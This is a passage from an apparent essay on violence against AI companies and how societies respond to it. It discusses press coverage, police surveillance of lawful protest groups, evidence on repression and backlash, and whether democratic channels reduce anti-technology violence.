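Newspapers can also affect the danger. Two days after the first attack, the police arrested two people over a shooting near Altman's home, which OpenAI said had nothing to do with him. Mowshowitz criticises The San Francisco Standard for printing the address and a photograph of the house in its report. Readers would have lost almost nothing if it had left them out.

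### Police monitoring of lawful opponents

The police need to investigate threats, and the federal prosecutor in the Altman case said he would treat it as domestic terrorism. But investigators can easily extend their suspicion to everyone who shares the suspect's opinions. In January 2020 *The Guardian* revealed that counter-terrorism police in south-east England had listed Extinction Rebellion, a non-violent climate group, in a guide to extremist ideologies alongside neo-Nazis and jihadists. The police withdrew the guide and admitted an error of judgement.

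From 1968, undercover British police officers infiltrated more than a thousand political groups, most of them no threat to anyone, and some officers deceived women into long relationships. A public inquiry's 2023 interim report, which covered the years up to 1982, concluded that the ends had not justified the means. Officials had defended their own drastic measures in a similar way, by arguing that deceiving lawful campaigners was the smaller harm.

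Surveillance also makes it harder for a movement to restrain its own members. Stop AI's members were willing to talk to the police, so the group called them about Kirchner. Activists who suspect the police see their whole movement as dangerous may hesitate to call. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues more generally that states sometimes suppress the trust people need to act together under shared rules.

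These calls matter because, as Gill and colleagues found, most lone attackers tell somebody about their intentions. Michael Williams, John Horgan and William Evans reported in 2016 that friends are often best placed to notice that someone is moving towards violence, but may say nothing for fear of damaging the friendship or getting the person into trouble. An advice line that people could ring without starting a criminal investigation might help. Several countries have such services, but attacks are so rare that it is very hard to show that any of them has prevented one.

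Harsh government responses to violence can provoke more of it. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British interventions in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a large military operation, was followed by a lower risk of attacks, and the results overall fit backlash better than deterrence. Dugan and Erica Chenoweth found that Israel's repressive acts between 1987 and 2004 either had no effect or were followed by more terrorism, while its conciliatory acts were generally followed by less. Both studies concern armed groups with wide popular support, so they are only weak evidence about how to treat a few isolated people who fear AI.

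### Do democratic channels reduce violence?

Many people who write about anti-technology violence recommend giving citizens more say over the technology. Abrams argues for strengthening democracy, and Lubrano advises governments to engage with critics of AI instead of dismissing them as enemies of progress. Lubrano's example is the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machines that threatened their livelihoods. After the Altman attack, Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same argument for peaceful protest, saying it would "give people something other than violence to do".

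This advice is plausible but largely untested. Comparisons between countries don't clearly support it, since democracies have often recorded more terrorist attacks than dictatorships. That may be partly because a free press reports them and the police have less power to prevent them. James Piazza found in 2011 that countries whose minorities faced economic discrimination had more domestic terrorism, which suggests that how a country treats people with grievances matters as well as whether it holds elections. Neither comparison can show what would happen if a democracy gave its citizens more influence over AI.

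The two AI cases also show the limits of the idea. Kirchner helped lead a protest group and, by Hall's account, had become exasperated by its slow progress. Moreno-Gama had been advocating peaceful measures, according to his lawyer. If the allegations against them are true, both men had lawful ways to act and lost faith in them. Protest can give people something to do, but it may not satisfy someone who expects extinction within a few years and sees companies continuing as before. After Kirchner left, Hall said that Stop AI would put more emphasis on the possibility of a good future and less on frightening people, which might help with this despair.

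Evidence is scarce outside AI too. In a 2006 review, Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, but only seven evaluations of counter-terrorism measures that met their fairly modest standards. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, although other kinds of attack increased. Researchers have learned more since then, mostly about attitudes and online behaviour. No one has evaluated whether a movement's public condemnations, rules for volunteers or choice of words make an attack less likely. The case for these measures is that they require few resources, some are right for other reasons, and a movement can adopt them without giving up its warnings.
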